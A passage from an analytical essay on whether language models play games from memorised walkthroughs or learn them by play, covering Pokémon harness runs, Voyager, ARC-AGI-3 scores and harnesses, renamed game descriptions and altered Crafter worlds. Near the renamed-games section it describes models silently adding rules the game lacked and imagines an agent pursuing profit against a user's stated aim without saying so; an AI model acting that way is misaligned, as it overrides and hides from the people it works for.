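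Finishing a video game is an ordinary human goal, so these runs can't show whether a strange goal makes a model less competent. But they are relevant to the strong version of the sceptical view, that models lack skills people haven't written about. If models finish the documented games but make no progress in similar games without walkthroughs, much of their skill probably came from the walkthroughs.

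### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5

In early 2025 David Hershey of Anthropic began livestreaming Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red*, and other developers set up similar projects for Google's and OpenAI's models. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) and *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), an essay by long-time viewers of the stream, describe several of the main runs.

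| Date | Model | Game | Help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Data from the game's memory, a navigation tool, notes | Got near the third gym in about 35,000 actions; never finished |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Map of explored areas, path-finder, critic | Finished, in 406 hours on its second full run |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | A separate custom design | Finished in 6,470 steps |
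| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Fairly minimal, but with a small map | Finished in 9,454 steps |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, with some changes | Stuck in Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | New tools for zooming in and storing screenshots | Finished |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed, a remake of Red | Screenshots only, according to Anthropic | Finished |

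The runs in this table differ in too many ways to be ranked. Karten and colleagues ask whether Gemini 3 Pro's 173-hour completion was better than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road, and nobody can answer that. Even a "step" varies in size. Opus 4.7 could press more buttons per step than earlier Claude models, and one viewer who studied the data suspects it needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to get equally far.

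### What the harnesses did for the models

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the help Gemini received while playing Pokémon. The harness read the game's memory, labelled each tile as water, grass or ground, and kept a map of everywhere Gemini had been. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini criticised the first one's play. Two more instances had special prompts, one for finding paths and one for boulder puzzles. The developer, Joel Zhang, added the instance for boulder puzzles only after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road and slowed down on the rest.

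The path-finder among these specialists was Gemini itself, not a conventional route-finding program. It was instructed to simulate a search algorithm step by step and check the resulting route against the map. In that respect, the harness organised reasoning the model could already do. The model also mattered a great deal. In the same harness, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made much slower progress and often missed even simple paths.

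Karten and colleagues tried to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. They describe each harness by how it presents the game, the tools it offers, how it handles memory, the feedback it gives, and whether the model has had further training for the task. They then ran five models in one harness through the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first gym. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Average human players needed 1 hour 22 minutes, and an expert speedrunner needed 18 minutes. In a 2025 competition the same researchers organised, no model made more than trivial progress in *Emerald* without an elaborate harness.

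In the AI Village's games week, seven agents with ordinary computers won nothing. They included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both had finished a Pokémon game using a harness built for the game. According to *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, GPT-5 chose Minesweeper within a minute and never came close to winning. Its moves were about as good as random ones, apparently because it couldn't see the board accurately. It also spent a day and a half on a spreadsheet for tracking the scores. Gemini tried more than 19 games and gave up on most of them because it mistook its own misclicks for bugs.

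The agents failed at Minesweeper, chess and Sudoku, although the web is full of advice on all three. Reading about a game evidently doesn't make up for misreading the screen. Some failures had little to do with skill at games. The agents could act only once every few seconds, which made Tetris hopeless, and o3 spent nearly the whole week looking for a spreadsheet that probably didn't exist. The agents did best at games that suited a slow text model. Claude Opus 4 solved one of six linked word puzzles, and Gemini made some progress in a game that mostly involves waiting.

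Newer models need much less help. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it announced that the model had finished *FireRed* from screenshots alone, but it published no code, step count or cost. To check the claim, Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, built a harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot, its own notes and summaries of earlier play. It had no map and no data from the game's memory, and the game kept running while it thought. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This single run covered only one of the game's eight badges, but the result was far better than anything Karten and colleagues had reported for models without an elaborate harness.

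### Knowing the story and losing the way

Qingze Hu was ready to report a successful replication until Fable 5's reasoning logs suggested that the model already knew the game. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote down a plan to beat its rival, walk north to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The parcel didn't come up in the game until turn 219. Fable 5 also used the official English place names in its notes, although it was playing a Chinese fan translation that showed them in Chinese.

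The prompt had told Fable 5, in capital letters, not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. Hu argues that no such instruction can work fully, because a model needs some prior knowledge even to recognise a dialogue box. Zhang had tried something similar with Gemini, telling it for its second full run to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about events and item locations. That run took 406 hours, compared with 813 for the first. But the boulder specialist was now available from the start, so we can infer little about the instruction's effect from the time saved.

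In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), Ashok, Shen and colleagues describe a scene from *Red* in which thirsty guards block the roads into Saffron City. The player has to buy them a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another town. People find this out by exploring, but GPT-5 could describe the solution before starting the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused the scene with its counterpart in the remakes, where the guard wants an item called Tea. It spent many hours looking for Tea in *Blue*, which doesn't have it. Zhang therefore had a good reason to try the instruction. In the second run, Gemini avoided several such mix-ups, though Google's report suggests that the instruction may also have hindered it in a few important places.

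Even correct knowledge of the game often didn't help. *Research Notes* (2025), by an anonymous hobbyist, compares Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in nearly identical harnesses. All three had learned that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town, yet they often mistook his aide for him and spent hundreds of actions trying to trigger the scene. Most attempts began with the model walking to a bed or a potted plant that it had misidentified as the stairs. Although the harness marked walls in red and open ground in cyan, the models sometimes tried to walk through the walls.

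Later Claude models lost most of their time in similar ways. Claude Opus 4.5 reached an office building in 29,000 steps, then searched it for more than 50,000. The key it needed was lying on the floor, but it tended to dismiss items on the ground as worthless or mistake them for people. Opus 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road, where it had to push boulders onto switches, because it usually mistook the switches for decoration or items. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches, which was enough for it to finish the game. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* notes that the models know the order of events and roughly where the main items are, but almost nothing about how to solve individual puzzles.

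Battles show a similar gap between knowing and doing. Each Pokémon has a type, such as fire or water, and each type is strong against some others. Gemini, which had started with a fire Pokémon, lost to a gym leader who uses water Pokémon. It then spent over 24 hours training two Pokémon that are strong against water, as any walkthrough would suggest, and won the rematch. But the web's advice helps less against human opponents, who choose their teams in secret and adapt as they play. In Karten and colleagues' competition, language models lost to specialist programs that used search or had learned from millions of battles. This fits the view that training on scored outcomes teaches skills that reading doesn't, although these specialists were not language models with extra training.

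Gemini solved at least one problem that no walkthrough could have covered. On a sloping road that pushes the player south, it landed on a tile blocked on every side except the north. A person could escape by pressing buttons quickly, but the harness added a delay between presses. Gemini tried for four hours before escaping with Fly, a move that carries the player to any town already visited. Google stresses in its report that this trap could not occur in the ordinary game. Guides do explain what Fly does, so Gemini found a new use for a familiar move. This is the same kind of achievement as storing prime-length strings on rented servers, but on a much smaller scale.

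### Minecraft and the order of tools

In Minecraft, players dig up materials and turn them into tools according to fixed recipes. The game has no set story, so an agent has to decide for itself what to do next. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues released Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to choose and carry out tasks without changing the model's weights. GPT-4 received a text description of the agent's surroundings and possessions and proposed a task slightly beyond what the agent had already done. It then wrote a short program to do the task and revised the program in response to error messages and events in the game. When GPT-4 judged the task complete, Voyager saved the program in a skill library for later programs to use.

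Replacing Voyager's curriculum with random tasks reduced the number of different items the agent obtained by 93%. A good Minecraft curriculum follows the order in which each tool makes the next one possible, from wood to stone to iron to diamond, and every beginner's guide explains that order. Voyager learned a lot during play, but GPT-4's training text largely determined what it tried to learn. Knowledge from that text could also mislead the agent. The curriculum sometimes included obtaining a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game at the time, a mistake similar to Gemini's search for Tea.

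Changing Minecraft's recipes would help to separate what an agent has read from what it can learn by playing. If a stone pickaxe required clay instead of cobblestone, an agent that relied on guides would keep collecting cobblestone, while one that could learn the rules from play would notice that the old recipe failed, try other materials and save the program that worked. Comparing results in the original and modified games would show how much worse the agent did when the guides were wrong, and how quickly it recovered.

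### Pokémon games with few walkthroughs

Fans have also made their own Pokémon games, with new regions and some new rules. Ashok and colleagues chose two with little documentation, *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*. They first asked leading models how to progress through these two games and the official *Red* and *Crystal*. The models recalled the steps of the official games almost perfectly, but less than 30% of the steps of the fan-made ones.

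The researchers then had Gemini 3.6 Flash play the games using a harness with tools for navigation, mapping, planning and memory. In *Red*, its first subgoal was to trigger the scene with Professor Oak by trying to walk out of town, though nothing on the screen had yet suggested this. Within 100 rounds it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival, walked to the next city and picked up the parcel. It got stuck only when it returned to the laboratory and kept trying to choose another first Pokémon. In *Brown*, it walked in and out of houses and talked to the people inside, but it never left the starting town or got a first Pokémon. The results for *Crystal* and *Prism* differed in the same way.

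This comes close to the experiment needed to test the strong sceptical view, with the same goal and harness but much less text about the means. The required actions were also similar. In *Red* the player has to try to leave town, and in *Brown* to walk south to the neighbouring town and find the professor. The agent could manage such a walk, since it reached the next city in *Red*. In *Brown* it had no reason to go and didn't find one by exploring, whereas a child who had visited every house would probably have tried the road.

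Qingze Hu's own comparison is weaker. In the same harness, Fable 5 failed to get past an early route in *Crystal*, and Hu suggests the model remembers that game in less detail. But the session's 763 turns were split across three starts, about 250 turns each, and Fable 5 had needed 278 turns to deliver the parcel in *FireRed*. GPT-5.1 had also finished *Crystal* with the help of a map. The route is a maze of one-way ledges, and knowing the plot wouldn't help a model find the gaps.

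Recall seems to matter more for long plans than for short tasks. Ashok and colleagues also tested models on 500 short tasks from ten Game Boy games, such as catching a fish or opening a door. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, completed 38.8% of the tasks in *Pokémon Red* and 72% in *Bomberman Pocket*, a game people have surely written far less about. The tasks may not be equally hard, but *Red*'s fame clearly didn't make its tasks easy for the model. Most of the failures the researchers examined came from misjudging positions on the screen or pressing a button at the wrong moment.

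If nobody has written a walkthrough, an agent could try to write one itself. Ashok and colleagues trained a program to seek out screens unlike any it had seen, then had Gemma turn the most surprising stretches of play into written advice. With this advice, Gemma's success in *Bomberman Pocket* rose from 72% to 88%. But its success fell by a quarter or more in two detective games, and its average over all ten games rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. Training a model on its own practice attempts cut the average to 22.6%. The researchers suspect that the model often misjudged whether an attempt had succeeded, and so was trained to repeat its mistakes.

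Ashok and colleagues conclude that even leading models can't play through such games without extensive human-made help. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested smaller, cheaper models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Fable 5 has apparently finished *FireRed* with almost no help, and running it on *Brown* would be much more informative than another run on *Red*. Hu proposes rearranging Kanto's geography so that remembering Viridian City as lying to the north would mislead a model. A model that relies mostly on recall would keep heading north, while one that can learn a new map would find the city after some delay.

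## Games invented for the test

Even the little-documented *Pokémon Brown* has gyms, badges and creatures with types, so a model can rely partly on what it learned from text about *Red*. To rule out recall, an experimenter has to make a new game and keep it off the web. A model that learns to play this game well can't be following a walkthrough. If the model fails, the experimenter can check whether the game was too hard by giving it to people who have never seen it.

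The best-known games of this kind are the 135 in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

### Meeting a game for the first time

One of the public games is called ls20, a name chosen to give no hint about the game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Each game in the collection uses some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. People see the grid as a picture, while a language model receives it as text. The model's prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but doesn't include an explanation of what counts as winning. After each action, the model receives the new grid and its current level.

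A sensible player would press one key, compare the grid before and after, and guess that the keys control whatever moved. The player also has to discover that the first level of the game ls20 allows three lives. Someone pressing keys at random would win that level about once in 355 attempts. First levels are meant to be easy because they take the place of instructions. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics, and the designers generally rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. Of the 13 people who tried ls20, six finished all seven levels.

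According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go" out of the games. They allowed only what they call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. To test for novelty, they judged two games probably too similar if one program that could play both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

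The player has to work out both how to win and what counts as winning, so a model whose skill comes only from descriptions of skilled play should do badly.

### The scoring rule and its critics

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions the AI took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. At launch the rule was

$$S=\min\left(1,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%, on that level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with seven levels, the first contributes 1/28 of the score and the last a quarter. In official runs, ARC Prize stops an AI that has used five times the baseline on a level, so the AI in the example would be cut off after 50 actions and score zero on that level.

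The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at launch that the rule doesn't measure machines and people on the same scale. The baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players, a demanding standard. ARC Prize soon found that in at least one level, an early choice made before the player could know better determined whether the shortest route was still available. One lucky run could set a baseline that careful players couldn't match.

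ARC Prize changed the rule in April. According to its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline is now the median player among those who finished each level. ARC Prize also raised the cap on *h/a* from 1 to 1.15, so that a player who does well on most levels can make up for one poor level. (The paper gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but squaring 1.15 gives 132%.) Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

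These games don't fully answer the complaint about scale. ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In its published results for the 25 public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Two of 14 players finished the game bp35. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 30% may therefore be closer to an ordinary person than it appears. The best model in March scored below 1%, which is poor by any of these comparisons.

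Another objection is that the score penalizes extra actions, although the model is told only to win. A model that finished every level with 1.8 times the baseline number of actions would score about 30%, roughly the same as a model that matched the baseline on a few levels and failed the rest. The score therefore understates how well the slower model pursues the goal it was given.

ARC Prize defends counting actions on the grounds that a program can sometimes win by trying everything. In a preview competition in 2025, the best entry used a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% by searching through as many possibilities as it could rather than working out the rules. Squaring the ratio widens the gap between such a program and a player who understands the game. ARC Prize also replies that its human testers had the same information as the models.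 The testers received $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, so they had a reason to hurry but no particular reason to save actions.

The rule favours AI in one respect, since it counts actions in the game but not the reasoning behind them. A model can write pages of reasoning before making a move. ARC Prize therefore reports the cost of each run alongside the score.

### The scores of 2026

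These are the main scores that ARC Prize verified on the semi-private games:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| By the end of June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Progress was slow at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8's score, reported in *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026), was still the best on 30 June. Opus 5 then scored nearly four times the previous record. It also solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

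ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This figure must be for the Provider Adapter harness, because a model that did so well could hardly have received the lower of Astra's two scores, 62.7%. OpenAI highlighted the higher score in its announcement. It has since released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Letting the model remember

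Much of the increase came from letting models keep their reasoning. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly here when it could finish *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and its short notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each action.

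The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so about 42 grids fill that space even with no other text. On a long level, the model would lose its record of the experiments that had shown what the keys do. GPT-4 had the same problem in the paperclip game, where its harness kept only the last ten turns.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on two features of the company's API, the interface through which developers' programs use its models. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thoughts from one action to the next. Compaction summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

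OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private set on which Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The two scores therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Opus 5 at these games. But the comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the settings is sound, since the model and the games stayed the same.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepts the point. In his reply, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses designed for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that every API user can turn on, as long as ARC Prize reports them and their cost. He concedes that comparisons between companies become less fair when they use different settings.

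ARC Prize's two harnesses for Astra reflect this distinction. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. Astra scored 98.4% with the Provider Adapter at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort, so thinking harder about each move evidently didn't make up for losing earlier reasoning. More effort still helped, since Astra scored only 38.6% with the Standard harness at medium effort. That run also cost more, about $48,000 compared with $26,000, because Astra needed more actions.

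The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. But the Provider Adapter harness more closely matches the conditions people played under, so its score is better evidence of whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game.

### Writing the rules down

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness called Schema that makes a model record what it learns as a computer program. The model first decides which grid cells form an object and which of the object's properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action will change the grid, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and revises it when a prediction fails.

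Once the program predicts the game correctly, the model can use it to plan. It can try a thousand moves in the program without taking any in the game, which is a great advantage under a rule that counts actions. The program also serves as *P(o | a)* in the argument from oracles, the part that predicts what each action leads to. Nobody had written down what the actions do, so the model had to learn it by experiment.

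The Schema harness scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing the models' weights. The researchers reported these scores themselves, and ARC Prize has not verified them. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

Other developers report similar successes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% on the public games for Tycho, a system that also tests an executable model of each game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with a general-purpose harness, and NVIDIA claims 100% for Opus 5 inside its own agent system.

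Scores on the public games should be treated with caution because anyone can study those games before building a harness. ARC Prize illustrated this by releasing a harness that replays human games and scores 100%. Astra's result is stronger evidence because it comes from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, though the foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks whenever it tests a model through a company's API.

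Astra also did some of what Schema requires without instructions from a harness. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for planning and tracking the state of play. Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. In March, ARC Prize had predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would become part of the models themselves, as had already happened with step-by-step reasoning.

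### A harness that worked on one game and failed on another

People often cite an earlier experiment to show that hand-built harnesses don't generalise. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. ARC Prize then tried it on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% either way.

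The game tr87 wasn't among the three that the researchers had used, although The Decoder's report at launch describes it as a known environment and bp35 as an unfamiliar one. The harness therefore helped on some new games and not others. Some of that difference may come from how hard the games are, since half of the 12 people who tried tr87 finished it, compared with two of the 14 who tried bp35.

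Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness, so it could read the grid and use the controls. Its failures without the harness must have had another cause, such as how it explored or kept track of what it had found.

### Practice on the genre

A model could also score well because its developer trained it on thousands of similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and hasn't explained the model's improvement. The Decoder notes that the company could have made puzzles in the same style and used reinforcement learning to reward exploration, rule discovery and recovery from mistakes, without seeing the test games.

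ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which asked models to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. While solving one of those puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that the numbers in its prompt represented, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make practice less useful by designing private games whose mechanics overlap little with those of the public games.

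Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, offers a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on the genre, though the results don't show what Anthropic trained on.

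Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though its overall score was much lower. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly, but by less than on ARC-AGI-3.

Kamradt is right that a single game can't settle the matter, but the difference in size between the two improvements is stronger evidence, and it makes some targeted practice seem likely. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model on bouncing balls. The model could recombine skills it had practised but gained almost nothing on problems that needed a new kind of solution. Astra came out later still, so its 99.9% could also partly reflect targeted practice.

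If practice explains much of the increase, that supports the view that models gain the skill through training on scored outcomes. The skill would still be fairly general. An agent that has learned to experiment with unknown controls, write down the rules and plan with them could do the same with the panel of unlabelled switches. But the skill might help less with a goal that requires a different kind of learning.

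### Other new games

Other collections of new games cover more varied skills, although their published results come from older models. In gg-bench (2025), a language model invents two-player games and writes the code for them, and other programs learn the games through self-play. The tested models receive the rules and a list of legal moves, so they don't have to discover how the game works. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7–9% of their games against the trained programs, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31–36%. Knowing the rules evidently wasn't enough to play well, but a human beginner would also find it difficult to beat opponents that had practised each game.

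GVGAI-LLM (2025) turned simple arcade games into grids of text characters and found that models of the time often made basic mistakes about space and planning. AI GameStore (2026) has 100 games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam. Seven leading models that accept images played short sessions of each game, and on most of the games even the best models scored less than 10% of the human average. Those results predate Opus 5 and Astra. They also reflect how well a model sees the screen and times its actions, as well as how well it learns the game. ARC-AGI-3 separates these skills by waiting for the player to act.

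Games outside ARC-AGI-3 show smaller signs of progress. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room dungeon, built in April 2026, in which the player has to find three keys and work out how a crank turns one of the rooms. Opus 5, running in the author's harness, was the first model to solve it. OpenAI also points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training cutoff. This run is weaker evidence of learning from scratch, because the web has a lot of advice on the first *Slay the Spire*.

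### Made by people, for people

Invented games still have a lot in common with older games. A designer made each one to be winnable, so players can assume that an object on the screen probably has a purpose, that the first level teaches something the later ones need, and that progress is possible. A model could have learned to expect all this from writing about other games, even if that writing never mentions ls20. Unlike these games, an unfamiliar machine or a chemical reaction isn't arranged so that a newcomer can understand it in 20 minutes.

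ARC Prize also tested 414 candidate games on people and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them had finished it without help. Suppose a player wins a game when the number of blue cells is prime. This rule is simple to program and a model might discover it, but ARC Prize would have sent the game back for changes if too few testers had thought of counting the cells. The games that remain are new, but people can guess their aims by looking at the screen and trying things.

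## Familiar games with changed names, rules or aims

A model can score poorly on an invented game for many reasons, from misreading the screen to forgetting earlier moves. An experimenter can narrow these down by changing one detail the model may have memorized, such as the names of the pieces, in a game it already knows. The drop in its score then suggests how much it relied on memory. Wu and colleagues used this approach when they tested addition in base nine.

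A drop in performance means little if the altered game is also harder for someone who remembers nothing about the original. Changing only the names avoids this problem because the game's structure stays the same. New rules or a new aim can make a game harder for everyone, so those experiments need a comparison with people or with a program that was not trained on text.

### The same games in other words

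*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested four models on 35 games, including chess, checkers and Connect Four. The games were written in Game Description Language, a formal notation for describing games to programs that have to play any game from its rules alone. Each description consists of facts and if-then rules. In tic-tac-toe, for example, one rule is that a symbol completes a column if it fills all three rows of that column.

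Each model received a full description and a sequence of five moves, and had to write out the exact position that resulted. The researchers then replaced the names throughout each description in three ways. The word "cell", for instance, became a random string ("AoinIj6"), a numbered placeholder ("term12") or an unrelated dictionary word ("openvessel"). These are the shares of positions that each model got exactly right:

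| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Random strings | 64% | 41% | 8% | 6% |
| Placeholders | 58% | 43% | 8% | 1% |
| Dictionary words | 52% | 31% | 1% | 0.1% |

The researchers call the loss mild, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro best. Its drop with random strings was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and the average overlap between its predicted facts and the correct ones rose slightly. But GPT-OSS 120B kept only about a fifth of its correct predictions with random strings or placeholders, and almost none with dictionary words.

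Dictionary words probably hurt performance most because their everyday meanings interfered. Świechowski and colleagues suspect that placeholders such as "term12" and "term13" cause a different problem because they are easy to mix up. Meaningful names also seem to help a model keep track of the game over several moves. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between original names and placeholders grew from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten.

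So the strongest model could follow most of these games without familiar words, and it could hardly have recited the answers from descriptions it had read. However, the task was to simulate the games, not to win them. In terms of the argument from oracles, it tests whether a model can predict an action's results, but not whether it can choose a good action.

Models made some mistakes by assuming rules that the game descriptions didn't contain. The description of a game called *farmers* lacks two common-sense rules about what happens to a player's other goods when the player buys or grows something. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the gap when the researchers asked whether the description had mistakes. But when asked to predict positions, the models filled in the missing rules and got the positions wrong. They didn't mention the added rules, partly because the prompt had forbidden any comments.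 In small versions of checkers, models often kept the unused white squares after the opening position, although under the rules as written those squares disappear.

Most users would welcome such repairs, but they could be a problem for an agent with a strange goal, because a strange instruction can look like a mistake. If someone really wanted a shop to sell as little as possible, a model with this habit might run it for profit without saying so.

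A model can also remember positions, whatever the pieces are called. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) kept the names and rules of chess and varied how familiar the positions were. The models' moves got steadily worse as positions became less familiar, and illegal moves were most common in the least familiar ones. Outside highly familiar positions, the models struggled to beat a baseline that only followed the rules. But the main results come from models at their lowest reasoning settings, so they are better evidence of how the models play with little reasoning than of what they can work out with more.

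### Worlds where the recipes are wrong

In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) modified Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to unlock 22 achievements while staying alive. They changed the terrain, the survival rules, or the steps that turn materials into tools. In an altered world, lava might be harmless, cows might attack, or mining stone might yield diamonds. A program checked that every achievement was still possible.

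The researchers ran GPT-4 in several harnesses. One, ReAct, had it reason before each action. Another, Skill Library, was similar to Voyager but simpler. It had GPT-4 plan several steps ahead and saved the plans that worked. The researchers' own harness also had GPT-4 write down any rules it could infer from the results of each subgoal.

For comparison, they trained DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, separately in each world for a million steps. DreamerV3 had not been trained on any text about cows or diamonds, so its results roughly show how hard each world was in itself. The scores below average the success rates on all 22 achievements, adjusted for their difficulty.

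| What changed | DreamerV3 | ReAct | Skill Library | Skill Library with written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.2% | 8.0% | 8.3% | 13.0% |
| Terrain | 13.0% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Survival | 10.8% | 8.0% | 9.7% | 11.0% |
| Tool steps | 12.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Survival and tool steps | 15.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| All three | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Changing only the terrain or the survival rules did little harm. Changing the tool steps hurt Skill Library most, which Tang and colleagues attribute to its long plans and to its saving only successes, which made it hard to work out why a plan had failed. But the same change allowed diamonds to be dug up by hand, and Skill Library collected them more often than in the original game. It did much worse at building a table, which now took two diamonds.

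The world with changed survival rules and tool steps gives the clearest evidence. DreamerV3 scored slightly higher there than in the original game, although its total reward fell somewhat, so the world can't have been much harder in itself. Yet all three GPT-4 agents lost more than three-quarters of their score. What they had read about ordinary worlds no longer helped, and they learned too little from play to replace it. When all three things changed, DreamerV3 did badly too, so that row provides little evidence about memory.

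The researchers also told the ReAct agent the rules of both worlds. Its score in the changed world rose from 1.3% to 9.2%, compared with 11.6% in the original world when it was given the rules. This closed between half and two-thirds of the gap, depending on whether one uses the score or the total reward. So most of GPT-4's difficulty was in discovering the new rules, but it also had some trouble using rules that contradicted common sense.

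GPT-4 is outdated, and later work has mostly looked for better ways to handle changed rules. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) used Mars to test an agent that checks each action against a learned model of how the world works. *Baba is LLM* (2025) used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players rewrite the rules by pushing blocks of text, and reported that reasoning models still had difficulty with changing rules.

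The best evidence on current models comes from *Learn2Play Bench*, for which Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden rules. Many of the rules contradict common sense. In one game, players earn promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Each player knew the goal and the available actions, and played five or ten episodes of each game.

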